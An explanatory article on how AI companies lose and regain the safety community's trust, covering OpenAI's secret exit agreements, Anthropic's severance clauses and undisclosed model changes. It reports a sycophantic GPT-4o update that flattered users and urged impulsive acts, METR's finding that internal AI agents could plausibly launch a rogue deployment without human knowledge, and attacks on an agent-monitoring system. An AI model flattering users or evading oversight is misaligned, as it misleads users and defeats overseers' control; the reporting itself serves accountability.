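# How AI companies lose and regain the safety community's trust after disclosure controversies

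## What the safety community relies on AI companies to disclose

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and their competitors Meta and xAI. Researchers who study the dangers of these systems depend on the companies for many of their facts, because almost nobody else can see how a model behaves before its release or what goes wrong inside the companies. Since 2023, these researchers have learned several times that a company had withheld a fact, disclosed it late or described it misleadingly. A disclosure controversy is the public dispute that follows such a discovery.

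In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how large the various risks are. At the time, the companies had weak duties to share some of this information with governments and no duty to share any of it with civil society. California and the European Union have since made some disclosure compulsory, but in November 2026 details of the technology and its risks still came mainly from the companies, as the Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

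### Who the safety community is

The safety community is a loose group of researchers, outside evaluators, forum writers, funders and campaigners who work on risks from advanced AI. An outside evaluator is a separate organisation that tests a company's models or investigates its incidents. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Much of the community's debate happens on the websites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

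The community also includes safety staff inside the companies, so many of its members work for the firms they judge. Nobody has a good figure for how many. One forum writer guesses about half, but the available head counts suggest a smaller share. A September 2025 tally found about 1,100 people working full-time at AI safety organisations, some 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work, but it put only about 100 of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) gave a rough count of about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI, according to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*. If her figure replaces the lower one, company staff make up a little over a quarter of the total. Both counts are uncertain. Mentat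 objects that Olson doesn't define "safety", and a university researcher complained that the 2025 tally missed many academics. The guess of half may still be right if it includes people who came from the community and now do other jobs at the companies.

Worry about AI extends beyond safety teams. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported in his newsletter in 2026 that about 1,337 employees of Western AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help them pace AI progress.

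The safety community includes many insiders, but they often cannot share what they know. Of the thirteen people who signed the 2024 letter, five still worked at one of the companies, and four of those five withheld their names. The signatories wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns.

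### What outsiders cannot see

Companies use models internally before releasing them, and they hold some back. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an unreleased system called Model 2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 54.8% and 50.3% for two earlier Claude models. He could only guess why Anthropic had held it back, suggesting that it might be too specialised to sell or too dangerous.

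Outsiders with access to a company's internal models and information can reach conclusions that nobody could establish from its public products alone. In the first half of 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and non-public information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this access unprecedented. With this access, METR concluded that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge.

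Companies also leave gaps in what they disclose about test results, even when they publish long documents about them. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little danger of catastrophe from its models automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument rested on internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of faster research and a staff survey. The public got summaries of the results, while METR saw additional material and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Readers with only the published text would have found the argument much harder to assess.

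The safety community also relies on companies for information about their safeguards. According to METR's list of publications, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Incidents are even harder for outsiders to examine, because they have to know that something happened before they can ask about it. When AI agents played a part in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, METR investigated the agents' behaviour and published a brief account.

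Contracts and internal decisions are the least visible to outsiders, who do not see what an employee signs on leaving, who paid for a test, or how a company divides its computing power between safety work and new products. Anthropic conceded the general point in September 2026: "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic also announced a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff.

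Companies have an obvious commercial reason for some of this secrecy. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the 2024 letter, distinguishes trade secrets, which would help a rival copy a system, from the wider body of confidential information. This other information includes internal discussions and facts about safety systems that give no competitive advantage. Most of what the safety community asks for seems to be of this other kind, though the two overlap. For example, a figure for how much AI speeds up a company's research is relevant to risk but also useful to a competitor.

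### The documents that companies publish

Without direct access, outsiders rely on documents from the companies. A system card, which some companies call a model card, describes a model's safety tests and risks and is normally published when the model is released. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model abilities require which safeguards. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in 2023, and other large developers followed. A postmortem is a written account of a failure, its causes, and what will change. In 2026, Anthropic also began to publish risk reports, which are longer than system cards and make a case about how dangerous the company's models are as a whole.

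A system card reports tests that the reader mostly cannot repeat. A safety framework is a company's promise about how it will act, which the company can usually amend. With a postmortem, the reader depends on the company for both the facts of the failure and the explanation.

The timing of a disclosure matters as well as its content. The reporting lag is the number of days between a release or incident and the public report on it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events only up to 15 July. Mowshowitz said a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long because the models were changing so fast.

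### What people stake on a company's word

Some people in the safety community use these documents to choose employers. When a group of researchers left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic, they said they would put safety first. Prominent members of the community encouraged engineers to apply, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours still recommended jobs there in 2025. Wealthy supporters invested in the company's early rounds. If the company's account of itself was wrong, an engineer who took such a job spent years speeding up the AI development they feared.

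Policy advice also depends on companies keeping their written commitments. In 2023 the researcher Paul Christiano, then a trustee of the body set up to help govern Anthropic, argued that good safety frameworks could greatly reduce risk and that voluntary adoption would make effective regulation more likely, but that the frameworks were no substitute for regulation. Anyone who cited these benefits to a legislator was in effect vouching that companies would do what they had written.

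Evaluators such as METR risk their reputations when they review a company's report, because readers take the review as a reason to believe or doubt the company. Yet METR said the methods it used in its 2025 review of an Anthropic report would not hold up against a developer trying to game them. METR also needs the companies' goodwill to do its work. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that the companies give it access to models and free use of them. The same page lists fifteen evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, twelve of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three were of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose models anyone can download and test without asking.

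### Trust, and two ways of breaking it

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) presents the model of trust that later researchers have most often built on. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that it will do something that matters to the person trusting it, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Trusting an AI company in this sense means being willing to rely on its word when one cannot check it and being wrong would have serious consequences.

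By this definition, neither cooperation nor predictability is enough to establish trust. People cooperate with parties they distrust when a third party will punish cheating, when little is at risk, or when they have no alternative. So an evaluator may keep working with a company it doesn't trust because it has no other way to see the models. Mayer and his co-authors give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Nobody brings the boss bad news because everyone can predict the reaction.

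In the model, three perceived qualities make a party trustworthy, and a lack of any one can undermine trust. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a company that trains excellent models may still be bad at tracking its own incidents. Benevolence is the belief that the other party wishes you well, apart from any profit it makes. Integrity is the belief that it holds to principles you find acceptable. People judge integrity by the party's past consistency, credible reports from others, and whether its actions match its words. A firm that consistently pursues profit at any cost does not earn a reputation for integrity unless you accept that principle.

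Mayer and colleagues add a fourth factor, the truster's propensity to trust, which varies from person to person and matters most when the truster has little other information. This helps explain why two forum writers can read the same system card and reach opposite views. Mayer and colleagues also propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, and that benevolence matters more as the parties get to know each other. Most people in the safety community never get to know an AI company that well, so they probably continue to judge companies mainly by integrity.

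The model describes one person's trust in another inside an organisation, and the paper that introduced it warns against shifting between levels of analysis. This limits its use here, because a company is thousands of people. An outsider may trust the safety researcher who wrote a system card and distrust the executive who decided when to publish it.

The three qualities suggest two kinds of breach. People put a competence failure down to error or lack of ability. In August and September 2025, some users got worse answers from Claude, which Anthropic blamed in a postmortem on three infrastructure bugs that its own checks had missed. People put an integrity failure down to dishonesty or a broken promise. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company, and tied it to their vested equity, the stake they had already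 earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the whistleblower support group AIWI.

Much of the argument in a disclosure controversy is over whether the company lacked integrity or was careless, because the same event can be attributed to either. Some Claude users suspected that Anthropic had made the model worse to save money, which would have been an integrity failure, and Anthropic denied it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the outcry over the exit agreements by saying that he had not known about the equity provision, which, if true, means that carelessness was part of the fault.

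### The episodes from 2023 to 2026

Users, departing employees, journalists and evaluators revealed most of the facts in these disputes. The latest disputes are about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August 2026 with the less certain private version that METR read. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice of how much Anthropic had removed from it. Companies also drew criticism in 2026 for how long they took to report incidents with their own AI agents.

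| When it came out | Company | What it had not disclosed, or had changed | How it came out | How the company first answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | What had changed between versions of its GPT-4 model | Users complained; university researchers compared the March and June versions | A vice-president denied that the model had got "dumber" |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Exit agreements that put vested equity at risk | Kokotajlo wrote about his refusal to sign (AIWI); journalists obtained the documents | Altman said he had not known, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity |
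| January 2025 | OpenAI | Its funding of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems for testing AI, and its access to most of them | A forum post drew attention to a late addition to the FrontierMath paper | Epoch AI, which made the test, said its contract had kept it from speaking sooner |
| April 2025 | Google | The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, missing at release | Journalists noticed the gap | Google called the release experimental and promised a card later |
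| April 2025 | Meta | A special version of Llama 4 behind a high leaderboard rank, mentioned only in small print | Researchers saw that it differed from the version people could download | Meta said it experiments with many custom variants |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Bugs that had made Claude's answers worse | Users complained for weeks | Anthropic confirmed bugs and denied lowering quality on purpose |
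| September 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT's switching of some messages to a different model | Users noticed the switch | OpenAI said ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | The RSP's pledge to stop training if safeguards fell short, now dropped | Anthropic announced the new version | It argued that stopping alone would not help while rivals went on |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Doubts, in the private version of a risk report, about whether AI had already doubled its research speed | METR's assessment (Brinsa) | No immediate comment on the assessment (Chan and Huamani) |
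| November 2026 | Anthropic | Most of the evidence that METR had found most informative | METR used its right to say that Anthropic had made redactions (METR) | Anthropic said the material could speed up other AI developers |

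## Exit agreements that forbade criticism

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements gave departing employees, the people who knew the company best, a strong financial reason not to criticise it and forbade them to mention that reason. The pressure came from how OpenAI paid its staff, many of whom earned more in equity than in salary. Because the company was private, they could not sell that equity on a stock market and had to wait for a tender offer, in which OpenAI arranged for current and former staff to sell part of their stake.

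### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

The papers that OpenAI employees signed on joining required them to sign a "general release" within sixty days of leaving or lose their equity, including the part that had vested. A general release is normally an agreement to give up legal claims against an employer. Nobody at OpenAI who spoke to Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who uncovered the practice, had given the clause much thought.

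People leaving OpenAI found that the release covered far more than legal claims. The LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes its main terms. Signers promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, and not to interfere with its relations with employees, suppliers or investors. They also promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever", and anyone who broke these promises was liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur. Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that the ban on criticism lasted for life, and that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it.

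In exchange for signing the release, departing employees kept only the equity they had already earned, which most people in the technology industry regard as much theirs as salary already paid. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take it back was "egregious and unusual".

OpenAI also gave departing employees little time to sign. In two cases that Vox examined, the papers expired after seven days, although the contract allowed sixty. One employee asked for another week to review them, and a company representative replied that the signature was due within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

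One former employee declined to sign the first version and went to a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed, which would have left him with a stake he had no way to sell. Because it could make this second threat, OpenAI could truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

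Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024, also refused to sign. He wrote on LessWrong that the equity he was giving up was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He did not yet know what he would want to say about OpenAI, but he wanted to keep the right to say it. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so he could give his opinion of the company but not reveal most of what he had learned there. Because he had never agreed to keep the exit papers secret, he could also confirm publicly what refusing to sign them had cost him.

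### Six days in May 2024

In the week of 13 May 2024, OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-4o, and lost the two leaders of its long-term safety team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", and people outside the company began to guess why. On Friday 17 May, he said publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". In her first report, published the same day, Piper offered an explanation for why so few employees who had left earlier had said anything.

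OpenAI did not comment in time for publication. Afterwards, a spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources close to the company took this as a change of policy. When she asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised on X on Saturday 18 May. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but repeated that OpenAI had never used it. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the company's strategy chief, wrote in a message to staff, which later leaked, that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier.

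On Wednesday 22 May, Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, answered questions about the agreements at a weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Vox published the documents that day. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated that departing employees had to sign a release to keep their vested units. Lightcap had signed the release itself, in one case as late as 29 April. If Kwon's "month" was right, the team had probably noticed the problem by then. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, for the company that handles OpenAI's equity. They allowed OpenAI to reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero and to choose who took part in tender offers.

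Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew. Chief executives sign long documents drafted by lawyers, and he may never have read those clauses, but a lawyer would normally point out terms this unusual. When Vox asked OpenAI how the terms could have got into the papers without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologized without addressing the question. It is harder to believe that Kwon and Lightcap were unaware, because the exit papers they signed stated the terms briefly and clearly. Altman had described a failure of competence, in which nobody senior had noticed a bad clause. After the documents came out, many commentators concluded that he had lied, which would make it a failure of integrity.

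On Thursday 23 May, OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement (NBC Los Angeles, 2024). It also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms or the non-solicitation terms, which restrict leavers from recruiting former colleagues. Its standard exit papers would no longer include a non-disparagement clause. OpenAI made one exception, for non-disparagement terms that were "mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage the leaver. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering a majority of past employees.

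Piper thought this was a big improvement on the first apology, but noted that OpenAI had still not promised to let people sell their equity no matter what they had signed or said. A spokesperson had told her only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change. This answer covered people who join competitors but did not address whether critics could sell.

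### How a gag clause makes silence uninformative

Before May 2024, an outsider could have taken some comfort from how rarely former OpenAI employees complained. An example with invented numbers shows how badly this could mislead. Suppose the outsider thinks a company is equally likely to have serious safety trouble or not. Twenty people have left, and each decides independently whether to speak out. Each has a 10% chance of speaking out if there is trouble, and a 1% chance of complaining about something that sounds like trouble if there is none.

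If there is trouble, the chance that all twenty stay silent is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If there is no trouble, it is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Silence is therefore good evidence that the company is healthy. By Bayes' rule, the probability of trouble after total silence is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.82), or about 13%.

If everyone has signed a gag clause that cuts both chances tenfold, to 1% and 0.1%, the outsider should expect total silence in either case. That silence lowers the probability of trouble only to about 45%.

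| Who may speak | Chance of total silence if there is trouble | Chance of total silence if there is none | Probability of trouble after total silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty | 12% | 82% | 13% |
| Ten of the twenty | 32% | 90% | 26% |
| None without breaking the clause | 82% | 98% | 45% |

An outsider who does not know about the clause will use the first row when the last one is correct. The secrecy term therefore did additional harm, because if OpenAI had openly barred departing employees from criticizing it, people would at least have known to ignore their silence.

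In the same example, a single critic is stronger evidence of trouble when everyone has signed the clause. If exactly one of the twenty speaks out, the probability of trouble rises to about 89%, compared with about 62% when everyone is free to criticize, because hardly anyone would break a gag clause if there were no trouble.

These assumptions only roughly describe real departing employees. They talk to each other and often wait for somebody else to speak first, so silence from twenty of them is weaker evidence than it would be if each had decided independently. A clause may also deter people with small complaints more than people with grave ones, in which case silence is stronger evidence than the table suggests.

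### How many people OpenAI released

After the memo, outsiders were roughly in the position described in the table's middle row, since they did not know how many people could now talk. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, posted within days of the memo, listed former staff and estimated that over 500 might have signed. Only five had publicly reported being released. Some of the others held senior posts at the US and UK government institutes for AI safety or at organisations that test AI models. One worry raised in the comments was that OpenAI had released ordinary staff but not the people whose criticism would matter most.

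The post proposed a remedy modelled on the "warrant canary", a notice on a company's website stating that it has never received a secret government order for customer data. The company removes the notice if it receives one. Former OpenAI employees who were free to speak would say so publicly, so that others could again infer something from the silence of the rest.

The figure of 500 was an upper limit. Several people on the first version of the list, including one at METR and one at the UK institute, replied that they had never signed. But METR's head of research, Beth Barnes, had signed. Much of the safety community relied on METR for independent tests of OpenAI's models, and one of its leaders had a secret duty not to disparage OpenAI. Barnes had sold her OpenAI equity the year before to avoid a conflict of interest, had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism,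 and said that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. Another commenter objected that outsiders cannot check such a statement and would be unwise to rely on it, even if it is true.

Piper joined the discussion to say she was confident OpenAI had released people widely. She had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees before the memo, and all of them later told her they had been released. They had nothing obvious in common that would have let OpenAI pick them out. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and received no email, except people with mutual agreements. People who left earlier did not always get an email, but those she knew of had been released after writing to the company.

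This is better evidence than the low count of public announcements, because people had ordinary reasons not to announce anything. One early employee noticed that the email freed him from the ban on criticism but apparently not from the ban on mentioning that such a ban existed. He felt able to speak only after asking OpenAI for permission. Jacob Hilton, another former employee released from the ban on criticism, added that most people did not want to be linked to a controversy and had no wish to criticise OpenAI anyway.

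In some release emails OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, and in others that it was releasing the person from particular terms. Barnes pointed out that the original agreement could be changed only in a document signed by both sides, so the legal force of an email was unclear.

OpenAI most likely released nearly everyone who had signed a standard agreement, but the mutual agreements remained in force. According to Piper, Sutskever had one, and the OpenAI leaders who left to found Anthropic probably did too. Few people know more than they do about OpenAI's early arguments over safety. According to the Press Herald (2024), a company spokesperson said in August 2024 that OpenAI had voided the clauses for "all current and former employees" and did not mention the exception for mutual agreements. The company may have widened the release by then, or the spokesperson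 may have been imprecise.

### The open letter and the complaint to the regulator

The release did not affect the confidentiality agreements that people sign when they join. These were the main target of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter of 4 June 2024. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter. The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles.

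1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. It will set up an anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let them raise such concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
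4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI had just conceded most of the first principle. The fourth went much further, since it would sometimes let employees break a confidentiality agreement without punishment. The signatories accepted that once a company had a proper anonymous channel, employees should try it first. Until then, employees should remain free to go to the public.

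The May release did not settle the matter. Two of the anonymous signatories had already left OpenAI, so they still saw some danger in speaking openly less than two weeks after the memo.

Other insiders went to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Their lawyer argued in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (Kohn, 2024) that OpenAI's agreements clearly violated the Dodd-Frank Act, which protects people who report wrongdoing to the SEC. Vox had shown that people leaving OpenAI could not criticise it in public, and the whistleblowers alleged that its agreements could also discourage people from going to the authorities. The SEC forbids companies to obstruct such reports, and it had already penalised another company, KBR, over a confidentiality agreement. On 1 July the whistleblowers' lawyers wrote to the SEC's chairman to press for an immediate investigation.

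OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency, and that it had updated its documents. Staff for the Republican senator Chuck Grassley asked for records twice in July. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask for copies of the new agreements by 15 August and the number of times employees had asked for permission to talk to federal authorities. His spokesperson said that OpenAI had not handed over any of the agreements by the time of the letter. Without them, outsiders had to rely on the company's statement or ask someone who had recently left whether the contracts had changed.

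### Anthropic's severance agreements

In July 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a similar allegation about Anthropic. Citing private information he could not share, he wrote that the company had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to say anything bad about it or mention the promise. He knew of no threat to vested equity. Some current Anthropic employees replied that their contracts contained nothing like this. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI's current staff could have said the same, because the clause appeared only in OpenAI's exit paperwork.

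Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied for the company on LessWrong (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*). He wrote that Anthropic had never tied such clauses to vested equity, but had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It had come to see this as contrary to its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. He said Anthropic would not enforce old clauses against anyone who raised safety concerns. Anyone who had signed one was free to say so, he wrote, "and we regret that some previous agreements were unclear on this point". Jack Clark confirmed on Twitter that this was the company's official position.

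Habryka called the remark about unclear agreements "a straightforward lie", though he added a question mark. He was very confident that at least one employee's agreement had explicitly barred the employee from mentioning the clause.

The best evidence then came from Neel Nanda, a researcher who left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there. He confirmed that he had signed such an agreement in return for a cash payment, and he published the wording, which was clear. Each side promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other and to keep "the terms and existence of this agreement" confidential. Nanda had also signed the June letter against such clauses while he was forbidden to mention that he had agreed to one himself.

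McCandlish's sentence could still be literally true, since he wrote that *some* agreements were unclear, and agreements other than Nanda's may have been. But a reader would naturally have concluded that Anthropic had never clearly demanded secrecy, and in Nanda's case it had. McCandlish replied that Anthropic was not claiming that it had "never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement", only that everyone was now free to talk about having signed one. Habryka asked him to state outright that the company had used such agreements, but McCandlish's collected comments contain no answer.

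Anthropic gave people real permission to speak but, in the same sentence, described its past conduct misleadingly. It is hard to tell whether it did so on purpose. The description was a short aside, which could suggest careless drafting, but the error helped the company.

Commenters also objected to the timing, and one wrote that Anthropic should have disclosed the clauses when the OpenAI story broke. Anthropic began changing its contracts nine days after OpenAI's memo, so it had evidently seen the problem, yet it told nobody outside the company until Habryka forced it to. In the company's defence, the founder of a start-up wrote that both severance templates he had received, one from a leading investor and one from a leading law firm, banned disparagement and required confidentiality. If Anthropic's lawyers used a standard form, the original clause looks more like an oversight than a plan,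 but that does not excuse the company's silence for a month after it had decided to remove the clause.

Anthropic treated departing employees better than OpenAI did, at least in Nanda's case. It offered him new money instead of threatening what he had already earned, and it paid for an independent lawyer who negotiated changes for him. His agreement also allowed him to report crimes and regulatory breaches. The effect on outsiders was much the same, though, because they could not know he had promised not to criticize the company.

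Nanda asked Anthropic for a full release, beyond the exception for safety concerns, and got it. He then wrote that he had nothing very disparaging to say, broadly admired the company and had recommended its safety jobs to friends. His main criticism was that Anthropic was too willing to push AI capabilities forward and had not publicly explained how its policy on this had shifted. Outsiders could also have used this mostly favourable opinion, which his silence had concealed for two years.

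### The contracts since, and what leavers have said

By August 2024, both companies had said they had removed, or were removing, non-disparagement clauses from their standard agreements. Former OpenAI staff have since criticised the company under their own names. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told a reporter that nearly half of the staff who once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

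In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal court to let them file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Fortune (2025) reported. They accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. One of them, Todor Markov, also submitted a declaration about the exit agreements. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said Altman had directly lied to employees about how much he knew about the agreements and how involved he was. Markov's declaration is one person's account, and he had moved to Anthropic, a competitor. But under the old agreement, he could hardly have made it without risking his equity.

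*The OpenAI Files*, a critical dossier that two watchdog groups published in June 2025, also drew on insiders' accounts, according to Nolan (2025). The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 publicly disputed its reasons for dismissing them.

These cases show that people can now criticise OpenAI openly, but not how many still hold back. Some of the old pressures remain. Ho, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI to start a company, talked freely to Fortune (2026) about weak points in the big AI labs' business. He also said he was "stressing" over his vested OpenAI equity, which he could not yet sell and which made up a huge part of his net worth. He did not say that this affected his choice of words, but a former employee in his position still depends on the company for the chance to sell.

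Barnes argued in 2024 that confidentiality agreements did more to keep people quiet than non-disparagement clauses, because they cover anything a person saw inside the company. She said people also stay quiet because a company can informally make life harder for critics or their colleagues, and because researchers want to be seen as neutral experts. She wanted companies to clearly protect employees who report safety concerns, even when that means disclosing confidential information. She also liked an idea she credited to Paul Christiano. A company would mark certain public statements, such as a promise to pause development at a given level of capability, and employees could anonymously attach corrections that the company would have to display beside the statements.

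## Model changes that users were not told about

OpenAI's exit terms stayed secret until employees revealed them. A model change is harder to hide because millions of people see the model's answers, but users who suspect a change can rarely prove it.

### How a model changes while its name stays the same

A company can change several parts of a service such as GPT-4o without changing its name. It can train the model further and release the new weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, under the same name. GPT-4o in ChatGPT received five major updates in about a year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A company can also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message, or change a setting such as how long the model reasons before it answers.

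Another method is routing, or sending a user's message to a different model. DeepSeek announced that from 14 September 2026 it would send requests for its V4 Pro model to the smaller and cheaper V4.1 Flash. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) pointed out that customers who had tested their products on V4 Pro would get another model without having chosen it. Finally, a fault in the servers or software that run a model can unintentionally make its answers worse.

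Undisclosed model changes are hard to prove from outside the company because a model picks its words partly by chance, so the same question can get a good answer one day and a poor one the next. Suppose a model solves 80% of a programmer's tasks and a change lowers the figure to 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a standard statistical test, the programmer would need results from about 2,900 tasks before the change and as many after it. If the figure fell to 60%, about 80 tasks on each side would be enough. Few users keep such records, and by the time they notice a problem, the old version is usually no longer available to test.

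Routing can leave better evidence, because the technical data sent with an answer sometimes include the name of the model that wrote it. Without them, even specialists have to guess. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois whose lab studies routing, told Fortune (2025) that he believed ChatGPT sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, but he couldn't confirm it.

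### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It didn't announce the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day.

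OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, by 30 April. Sycophancy means excessive flattery or agreement. The company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised better training, wider testing and a choice of personalities for ChatGPT. It did not mention that anyone had doubted the update before release or promise to announce future changes. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer whose blog about language models is widely read, called the post "relatively thin". On OpenAI's own forum, the user who started the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* complained that there was no accountability and asked when people would be able to understand how the model changed from day to day.

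In a fuller postmortem on 2 May, OpenAI explained that during one stage of training, a model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this signal probably pushed the model towards flattery. OpenAI believed that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked good separately, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

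OpenAI also said that its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour had generally looked good, and that a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, a decision it described as "the wrong call".

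The testers' warning was vague and concerned tone and style more than flattery. A company that halted every release over such a feeling would release very little. The lack of a test for sycophancy is harder to excuse, because people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

OpenAI promised to tell users about future updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain each update's known limitations. It also promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the measured results looked good. Near the end of the same document, however, it weakened the first promise, saying only that it would try to tell users about small changes that could meaningfully affect how they used ChatGPT. This leaves the company to judge which changes are meaningful.

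Willison was delighted with the second account and compared it to a good report on a service outage. It was more useful than the first because it showed how the decision went wrong, and more believable because OpenAI had volunteered an embarrassing fact that outsiders could not have discovered.

### What OpenAI announced afterwards

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and abruptly removed GPT-4o. GPT-5 came with a router that chose which model would answer, and the router broke for part of a day. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman said the failure had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" and promised to make it clearer which model was answering. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users and promised plenty of notice before retiring it again, according to Neowin's *ChatGPT brings back GPT-4o, boosts limits after GPT-5 rollout backlash*.

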